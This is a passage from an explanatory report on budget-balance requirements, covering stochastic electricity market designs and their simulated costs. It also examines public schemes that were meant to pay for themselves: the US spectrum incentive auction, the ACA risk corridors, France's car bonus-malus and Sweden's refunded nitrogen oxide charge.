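| No loss in any scenario: consumers pay | $5,000 | $5,500 | $5,500 | $5,400 |

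### Enforcing both properties in every scenario

The last two rows come from the design that Kazempour and colleagues propose. They start from the known result that the schedule with the lowest expected cost is also the equilibrium of a market in which each generator maximises its expected profit. They then change the equilibrium so that each generator, and the company that runs the power lines, maximises its profit in each scenario separately, while keeping the day-ahead schedule the same in all of them. A firm that can always choose to do nothing won't accept a loss in any scenario.

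Someone has to cover the difference, so the design leaves consumers out of the equilibrium. The operator decides how much of their power to buy the day before and how much in real time, and in each scenario they pay exactly what the generators and the line company receive. Consumers are the bystanders from the first table. Kazempour and colleagues chose them because consumers in US markets already pay for refunds to generators that lose money, but note that the wind farms could take the role instead. If there are several equilibria, the design picks the one with the lowest average cost to consumers.

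In the small example, the flexible plant sells nothing the day before and runs only when the real-time price covers its cost. The medium plant produces 10 MW less, and the flexible plant makes up for this when the wind isn't strong. This raises the expected production cost from $3,880 to $3,910. Consumers pay less on average, but their bill now depends on the wind.

The larger test uses a standard model grid with 48 nodes, 28 conventional generators and two wind farms that supply 30 percent of demand on average. Kazempour and colleagues drew 300 wind outcomes for a single hour, planned with nine of them, and tested each plan on the other 291. In the first column below, consumers reimburse generators for any losses.

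| | Lowest expected cost, with refunds | No loss in any planned scenario | The same, with virtual bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nine planned scenarios** | | | |
| Average system cost | $46,997 | $54,554 | $90,404 |
| Average cost to consumers | $90,158 | $97,060 | $128,388 |
| Standard deviation of that cost | $1,200 | $20,836 | $84,726 |
| Scenarios in which a generator loses money | 3 | 0 | 0 |
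| **291 other scenarios** | | | |
| Average system cost | $47,156 | $47,717 | $47,717 |
| Average cost to consumers | $90,103 | $91,153 | $85,878 |
| Standard deviation of that cost | $1,079 | $38,401 | $8,980 |
| Scenarios in which a generator loses money | 130 | 0 | 0 |

In the planned scenarios, protecting generators from losses raises the system cost by 16 percent, or $7,557, while the losses it prevents average only $768. Nearly all of the extra cost comes from power cuts, which average 39 MW and are valued at $200 per MWh in the model. Consumers have no influence on the price in this design, so the price doesn't rise when they lose power, and some plants that could have supplied them stay idle.

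In the other 291 scenarios the operator clears the real-time market in the ordinary way, the price does rise to $200 when there are power cuts, and the system cost is only 1.2 percent higher. That 1.2 percent is probably the better estimate of the schedule's cost in practice. But the high prices hurt consumers, and the standard deviation of their bill is about 36 times as large as with refunds. The generators recovered their costs in all 291 scenarios, but Kazempour and colleagues have no proof that they always would.

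The design also makes the day-ahead price differ from the average real-time price. With refunds, both are $14.93 in the planned scenarios. Without them, the day-ahead price is $14.08 and the real-time price averages $16.49. Virtual bidders, who own no plants and sell in one market and buy in the other, can close this difference, but in the planned scenarios they also raise the average power cut to 236 MW.

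Refunds thus look cheaper in this test. Because consumers pay for them, they also leave no generator with a loss and no bill unpaid. Their weakness, according to Kazempour and colleagues, is that the operator chooses the schedule without taking them into account. The 2020 review *Short Term Electricity Market Designs* is more critical of guaranteeing both properties in each scenario than the 291 scenarios suggest. It describes a model that does so as coming "at the expense of very high system costs".

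Kazempour and colleagues recommend their design for analysis, not for running a market. With nine scenarios, it took 244 seconds to solve, compared with 0.2 seconds for the standard version, and they couldn't solve it with 15. According to *Adaptive Robust Optimisation for Frequency-Constrained Market Clearing Problem* (2026), even ordinary stochastic clearing remains hard to use, because it needs explicit probabilities and computers can handle far fewer scenarios than could occur.

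### Leaving some risk with the generators

Other designs guarantee one property in every scenario and the other on average. *Pricing Wind* (Zakeri, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that protects the operator in every scenario. Its day-ahead stage tells plants what output to prepare for, but no money changes hands until real time. The real-time stage is then an ordinary market whose prices always bring in enough to pay the generators, whatever happened the day before.

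The generators recover their costs only on average. In one example, demand is 100 MW and a wind farm will produce either 20 or 50 MW. A plant with a cost of $20 per MWh prepares to supply 30 MW, which is needed only if the wind is weak. The plant earns 3 cents if the wind is weak and loses 3 cents if it is strong. Zakeri and colleagues argue that any market that pays only for energy, and only in real time, has to allow such losses, because a plant that prepares and then sells nothing has no revenue at any price.

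They tested the design on the whole New Zealand market for 2014 and 2015, using the actual wind in each of 35,040 half-hours. Every generator recovered its costs in more than 96 percent of the half-hours. The table shows the total shortfall for a low assumption about the cost of adjusting output and for one ten times higher:

| | Settled every half-hour | Settled once a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, low adjustment cost | $10,671 | $575 |
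| 2014, high adjustment cost | $15,348 | $988 |
| 2015, low adjustment cost | $2,509 | $140 |
| 2015, high adjustment cost | $9,153 | $1,267 |

Letting gains and losses offset each other within a day removes 86 to 95 percent of the shortfall, so a very small refund fund would be enough. The new design lowered generation costs by only about 0.1 percent. But wind produced only 4 to 5 percent of New Zealand's electricity, and the country's hydroelectric plants can adjust cheaply, so neither figure is much evidence of what would happen in a market with 30 percent wind.

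Ariyarathne and Gangammanavar (2023), in *New Formulations and Pricing Mechanisms for Stochastic Electricity Market Clearing Problem*, make the opposite choice. Their prices let every generator recover its costs in every scenario, while the operator avoids a deficit only on average. They credit Cory-Wright and colleagues with an earlier design with the same properties for a market without day-ahead settlement.

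| Design | Operator avoids a deficit | Generators recover costs |
|---|---|---|
| Zavala and colleagues | on average | on average |
| Zakeri and colleagues | in every scenario | on average |
| Ariyarathne and Gangammanavar | on average | in every scenario |
| Kazempour and colleagues | in every scenario | in every scenario, at a higher system cost |

### Fixing the payments in advance

An operator can also set all payments before it knows the state, so the budget can't depend on the state. *A Chance-Constrained Stochastic Electricity Market* (Dvorkin, 2019) replaces the list of scenarios with the mean and variance of the wind forecast error. Each plant agrees to make up a fixed share of the error, whatever it turns out to be, and receives one price for its scheduled energy and another for its share. The schedule keeps each plant within its limits with a high probability, which the operator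 chooses.

Dvorkin concludes that the design avoids the trade-off between average and scenario-by-scenario guarantees. That may be too optimistic about the generators, because their payments don't change with the wind but they burn more fuel when it falls short. A plant that only breaks even on average would seem to lose money in those hours unless someone reimburses it.

Madavan, Dahlin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, also fix the payments in advance, but the uncertainty in their model is whether a power line will fail. Their operator minimises the cost of generation and reserves plus the conditional value at risk of power cuts, which is the average cost of the cuts in the worst share 1 − α of cases. With α = 0 this is the plain average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the cost in the worst case.

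In the three-node example, raising α from 0 to 0.9 increases the hourly cost of generation and reserves from $991 to $1,104. In return, the total power the operator would have to cut across the possible line failures falls from 31 MW to zero.

Whether the operator can pay for this depends on the prices. If they reflect only normal conditions, the operator can run a deficit, as it did in a test on a 24-node grid when α was above 0.7. If the prices also include the cost of congestion after each possible failure, Madavan and colleagues prove that the operator never runs a deficit, however cautious it is. The operator also collects enough to compensate generators whose instructions differ from what they would choose at those prices, at least if they consider only their profit from energy. Consumers pay these prices in every hour, even when no line fails.

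## Public schemes that were required to pay for themselves

Governments have written budget requirements into schemes for selling airwaves, insuring insurers, taxing cars and charging for air pollution. Whenever revenue and spending differed, somebody had to cover the shortfall or got to keep the surplus.

These schemes illustrate the choice between budget requirements, but they can't test the theorems, which compare the best possible rules under each requirement. None of these schemes was an optimal mechanism. If one lost money, its designers may have set the rates badly.

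### Buying television channels for mobile phones

In 2012 the US Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission to buy airwaves back from television stations and sell them to mobile companies. The FCC's *Expanding the Economic and Innovation Opportunities of Spectrum Through Incentive Auctions* (2014) set the rules.

In each stage of the auction, the FCC chose how much spectrum to clear, offered stations high prices to go off the air or move to a lower band, and then lowered its offers round by round. A station that refused an offer kept a channel in its old band. When the FCC could no longer fit a station into the remaining channels, it froze that station's price, so an owner's bids determined whether the station sold but not the price. The FCC had to raise the total of these frozen prices by selling the cleared spectrum.

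Under the final stage rule, the auction could end only if the buyers' bids covered the payments to stations, up to $1.75 billion for moving other stations to new channels, and the cost of the auction. The average price also had to reach a benchmark. If the bids fell short, the FCC lowered its target for how much spectrum to clear and ran another stage. The auction therefore had to avoid a deficit in the outcome that occurred, because no outside party would cover one.

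In the first stage, in 2016, the FCC tried to clear 126 MHz. The stations' prices added up to about $86 billion, and the mobile companies bid about $23 billion. It took 43 weeks and four stages to meet the rule, according to TV Technology's *Final Stage Auction Rule Met at $18.2 Billion*. By then the target was 84 MHz, the stations' prices came to about $10 billion, and total costs were just over $12 billion. The FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017) gives the final amounts:

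| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Winning bids, after discounts for small and rural companies | 19.32 |
| Paid to stations that gave up spectrum | 10.05 |
| Set aside for moving other stations (maximum) | 1.75 |
| Cost of the auction | 0.21 |
| Left over to reduce the federal deficit (minimum) | 7.31 |

Mobile companies got 70 of the 84 MHz. The other 14 went to devices that need no licence, as the FCC's chairman explained in Next TV's *FCC's Wheeler*. The FCC offered seven licences in each of 416 areas, or 2,912 in all, and sold 2,776 of them.

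The Treasury kept the surplus, which was 38 percent of the proceeds. The surplus was so large partly because the stations' prices fell much faster than the bids. Cutting the target by a third reduced the stations' prices by almost nine tenths, but the final bids were only about 14 percent lower than in the first stage. If raising a dollar in taxes wastes 30 cents, the surplus saved taxpayers a further $2.2 billion.

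The price benchmark made the rule stricter than a ban on deficits. According to Next TV's *FCC's Incentive Auction to End After Stage 4*, the first round of bidding in the last stage brought in $17.2 billion after discounts, far more than the costs. But the average price was just under three cents short of the benchmark, so the auction could not close until the next round.

The loss caused by the rule is hard to estimate. Mobile companies got less spectrum than the FCC had first hoped to sell them, but the trades that didn't happen may not have been worth making. The $86 billion doesn't settle the question, because a station's frozen price can be far higher than its value to its owner.

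### Insuring the insurers

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created new US markets for health insurance, which opened in 2014. Insurers had to set premiums for customers whose medical costs they could hardly predict. To persuade insurers to take part, Congress added a three-year scheme called risk corridors, in which the government would share their profits and losses (Ropes & Gray, 2020).

The Act's formula compared each insurer's medical costs with a target, roughly its premiums minus its administrative costs. If the costs were within 3 percent of the target, neither side paid. The government took half of the part of a gain between 3 and 8 percent of the target and 80 percent of the part beyond 8 percent, and it covered the same shares of a loss. An insurer with a target of $100 million and costs of $110 million was due $4.1 million, and one with the same target and costs of $90 million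 owed $4.1 million.

If the insurers' errors had cancelled out, the scheme would have broken even, because the formula treated gains and losses alike. But the Act neither set aside money for a shortfall nor capped the payments, as Health Law Advisor points out. In March 2013, shortly before insurers set their first premiums, the government said in CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2014* (2013) that the scheme didn't have to balance and that it would pay insurers what it owed them regardless of what it collected. In April 2014, after the first year's policies were on sale, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut all payments by the same proportion if collections fell short.

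Under the risk corridors program, profitable insurers owed $362 million for 2014 and unprofitable ones claimed $2.87 billion, so HHS paid 12.6 percent of each claim (HHS 2015). The department planned to pay the rest out of the next two years' collections. Any amount still unpaid after that would depend on money from Congress, as the American Hospital Association (2015) reported. But from 2015 to 2017 Congress barred the department from using general funds for the payments, according to Hurley (2020), in *Supreme Court Backs Insurers Over $12 Billion in Obamacare ‘Risk Corridor’ Payments*. The Network for Public Health Law's *Maine Community Health Options v. U.S* puts the deficit over the three years at $12 billion.

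The insurers sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against them, finding that Congress had in effect repealed the obligation. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* on 27 April 2020. It held that the words "shall pay" in the Act had created a debt of more than $12 billion, that the limits on funding had not cancelled it, and that the insurers could sue for the money (Gibson Dunn, 2020).

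The budget requirement changed twice. At first the government promised to cover any deficit. The department and Congress then tried to prevent a deficit in any year, which left insurers with the shortfall. Taxpayers eventually covered it, more than four years after the first cut. Meanwhile, an insurer that lost money in 2014 had received about an eighth of the cover it had counted on. Lamba's concern about a backer who withdraws when continuing means a loss fits this case well, except that a court made the government pay.

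The insurers' errors probably didn't cancel out because the insurers were all predicting the costs of the same new group of customers, so their results were correlated, like those of the pairs of traders who share a good or a bad year.

The Act also contained a scheme that could not run a deficit. Risk adjustment moves money from insurers with healthier customers to insurers with sicker ones in the same state. In simplified form, leaving out allowances for such things as age and the level of cover,

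transfer per customer = (insurer's average health risk / state's average health risk − 1) × state's average premium

The transfers add up to zero over all customers, because the state's average risk is the average of the insurers' average risks, weighted by their numbers of customers. If two insurers of equal size have average risks of 1.2 and 0.8, and the average premium is $400 a month, the second insurer pays the first $80 a month per customer.

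If everybody turns out to be 25 percent sicker than expected, the risks become 1.5 and 1. The ratio between them doesn't change, so the second insurer still pays $80 and neither gets any help with the extra costs. A formula that always balances can share out the differences between insurers, but it can't protect them all from a bad year. The risk corridors were meant to provide that protection, which required outside money.

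### Taxing dirty cars to subsidise clean ones

In 2008 France introduced the *bonus-malus*, a subsidy of €200 to €5,000 for buyers of new cars with low carbon dioxide emissions and a tax of €200 to €2,600 on cars with high ones. The government had promised not to raise taxes overall, so it planned for the tax to pay for the subsidy. Hervé Mariton, a member of parliament, examined the accounts for the finance committee. According to Mariton (2009), in *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation des effets économiques du bonus-malus écologique*, the first year went as follows:

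| € million | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Tax collected | 483 | 225 |
| Subsidies and administration | 483 | 439 |
| Balance | 0 | −214 |

Spending was below plan, so the whole deficit came from the missing tax revenue. Even in October 2008 the government still expected €283 million.

Buyers had switched to cleaner cars much faster than planned. Applying the 2008 rates to each year's sales shows the effect:

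| | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| New cars that qualify for the subsidy | 30.4% | 44.9% |
| New cars that would pay the tax | 24.2% | 13.9% |
| Balance per new car at 2008 rates | +€72 | −€143 |

If sales had been the same as in 2007, the tax would have raised about €480 million, almost exactly the planned amount. This suggests that the revenue forecast allowed for little or no change in purchases of heavily polluting cars, although the tax was meant to reduce them. The actual deficit was about €104 per car instead of €143, perhaps because some subsidies were still unpaid at the end of the year. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament said that some dealers were refusing to give customers the subsidy because the state was slow to reimburse them, and that it owed the largest dealers more than €100,000.

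The Treasury was able to cover the deficit only because the government had financed the scheme through a type of account intended for state loans and advances, which can be overdrawn. Mariton thought this type of account unsuitable, since the state would never get the money back. Under French budget law, a scheme financed from its own earmarked revenue must normally keep its spending within its receipts after its first three months. If that rule had applied, the government would have had to cut the subsidy or raise the tax during the year.

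Taxpayers lost €214 million, most of which went to car buyers. The average emissions of new cars fell from 149 to 140 grams per kilometre in one year, when the usual fall was one or two grams. Mariton attributes the fall partly to the scheme and partly to high fuel prices in early 2008 and then the recession, which pushed people towards cheaper and smaller cars. Cleaner cars cost less to run, so people may drive them further.

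Mariton concludes that a balanced scheme would have failed, because a tax that succeeds in discouraging purchases can't keep funding a popular subsidy. The government seems to have accepted this, since its 2009 budget planned for the scheme to run a deficit of €161 million. The argument is convincing if the tax and subsidy rates are both fixed in advance. A government could instead fix only the tax and pay out whatever it raised, but buyers would then choose a car without knowing the size of the subsidy.

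### Refunding a pollution charge

Sweden fixes only the charge it collects on nitrogen oxide emissions, so the refund varies with the revenue. Since 1992, operators of large boilers, gas turbines and engines that produce heat or electricity have paid for each kilogram they emit, at first 40 kronor and since 2008 50 kronor. Under section 15 of *The Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (Swedish Code of Statutes, 1990), the money left after administrative costs goes back to the same operators every year, in proportion to the useful energy they produced.

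Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), a report by the Swedish environmental protection agency, shows how this worked for 2024. Operators owed 573 million kronor. The agency added 20 million left over from the year before, took out 11 million for administration and 20 million as a reserve for appeals and corrections, and returned about 561 million. Divided by 65.2 million megawatt-hours, the refund came to 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour. Two boilers that each produced 100,000 megawatt-hours would have fared like this:

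| Emissions per megawatt-hour | Charge | Refund | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 500,000 | 861,000 | +361,000 |
| 0.3 kg | 1,500,000 | 861,000 | −639,000 |

A boiler broke even at about 0.172 kilograms. Of the 415 units that paid the charge, 113 got back more than they paid and 302 got back less. Most of the net payments came from the pulp, paper and wood industries, and most of the net receipts went to power and heating plants.

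Apart from the small reserve, which carries over, the budget balances every year because the refund is calculated last. The scheme needs no backer, and the operators absorb all the uncertainty through the size of the refund, which has ranged from 8.20 to 9.96 kronor since 2008. Charging one operator more also increases the others' refunds. In 2018 the agency rejected several companies' measurements and charged them on higher, calculated emissions, which helped raise everyone's refund from 8.41 to 8.86 kronor.

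### What the refund does to incentives

Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, compared the refunded charge with an ordinary tax. Let s be a company's share of all the energy produced under the scheme. If it cuts its emissions by a kilogram, it saves 50 kronor, but the total to be refunded falls by 50 kronor and the company loses a share s of that. It therefore gains

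50 × (1 − s)

For a company with 1 percent of the output, this is 49.50 kronor, so its reason to clean up is almost as strong as under a tax. The later journal version, *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience* (Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson, 2006), reaches the same conclusion for schemes with many producers.

The refund affects the incentive to produce, because each extra megawatt-hour brings the company about 8.61 × (1 − s) kronor. A boiler with average emissions pays 8.80 kronor in charges on that megawatt-hour and gets nearly all of it back, so the charge hardly raises its cost of producing more. Under a tax with no refund, it would pay the full 8.80 kronor, energy would become more expensive, and people would use less of it.

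Sterner and Höglund estimated that a tax would have cut output by only 2 to 3 percent, because the charge was less than a tenth of the cost of producing energy. If a kilogram of nitrogen oxides does 50 kronor of harm, producing 2.5 percent too much energy wastes only about 7 million kronor a year at 2024 levels.

The refund has a larger cost if the government could otherwise have kept the money. If raising taxes wastes 30 percent of the amount raised, a tax that brought in 573 million kronor would save about 170 million a year in the cost of other taxes. It is doubtful that Sweden could have had such a tax. Sterner and Höglund argue that polluters accept a refunded charge more readily. Two industry associations, Skogsindustrierna and Energiföretagen (2023), wrote to the Swedish government that the refund had helped make such a high charge possible, though they had a reason to say so because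 they were defending the refund at the time.

The refund also let Sweden leave out small plants, where measuring emissions would cost too much. A tax on large plants alone would have given companies a reason to move production to small ones. The refund largely removes that reason, because large plants as a group get their money back.

Emissions per megawatt-hour have fallen by about 57 percent since the charge began, though the charge may not explain the whole drop, because the plants must also meet limits in their permits. Emissions were 0.175 kilograms per megawatt-hour in 2014 and 0.176 in 2024, so progress has stopped. In *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, Naturvårdsverket argued that the refund weakened the incentive to cut emissions and subsidised energy from combustion. It proposed refunding only 60 percent of the money and extending the charge to about 30 boilers that burn waste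 liquor from pulp mills and had always been exempt.

Under Sterner and Höglund's formula, the smaller refund would hardly change the incentive to clean up. A company with 1 percent of the output would gain 49.70 kronor from cutting a kilogram, up from 49.50. The arguments for the change are that it would reduce the subsidy to combustion and raise revenue for the state. Including the exempt boilers matters more, because they emit almost 9,000 tonnes a year, compared with about 11,500 tonnes from all the plants that already pay. The agency estimated that the two changes together would cut emissions by 2,200 to 4,400 tonnes and cost operators 389 million kronor a year, most of which would go to the state. In the autumn of 2024 the government announced that it would bring the exempt boilers into the scheme.
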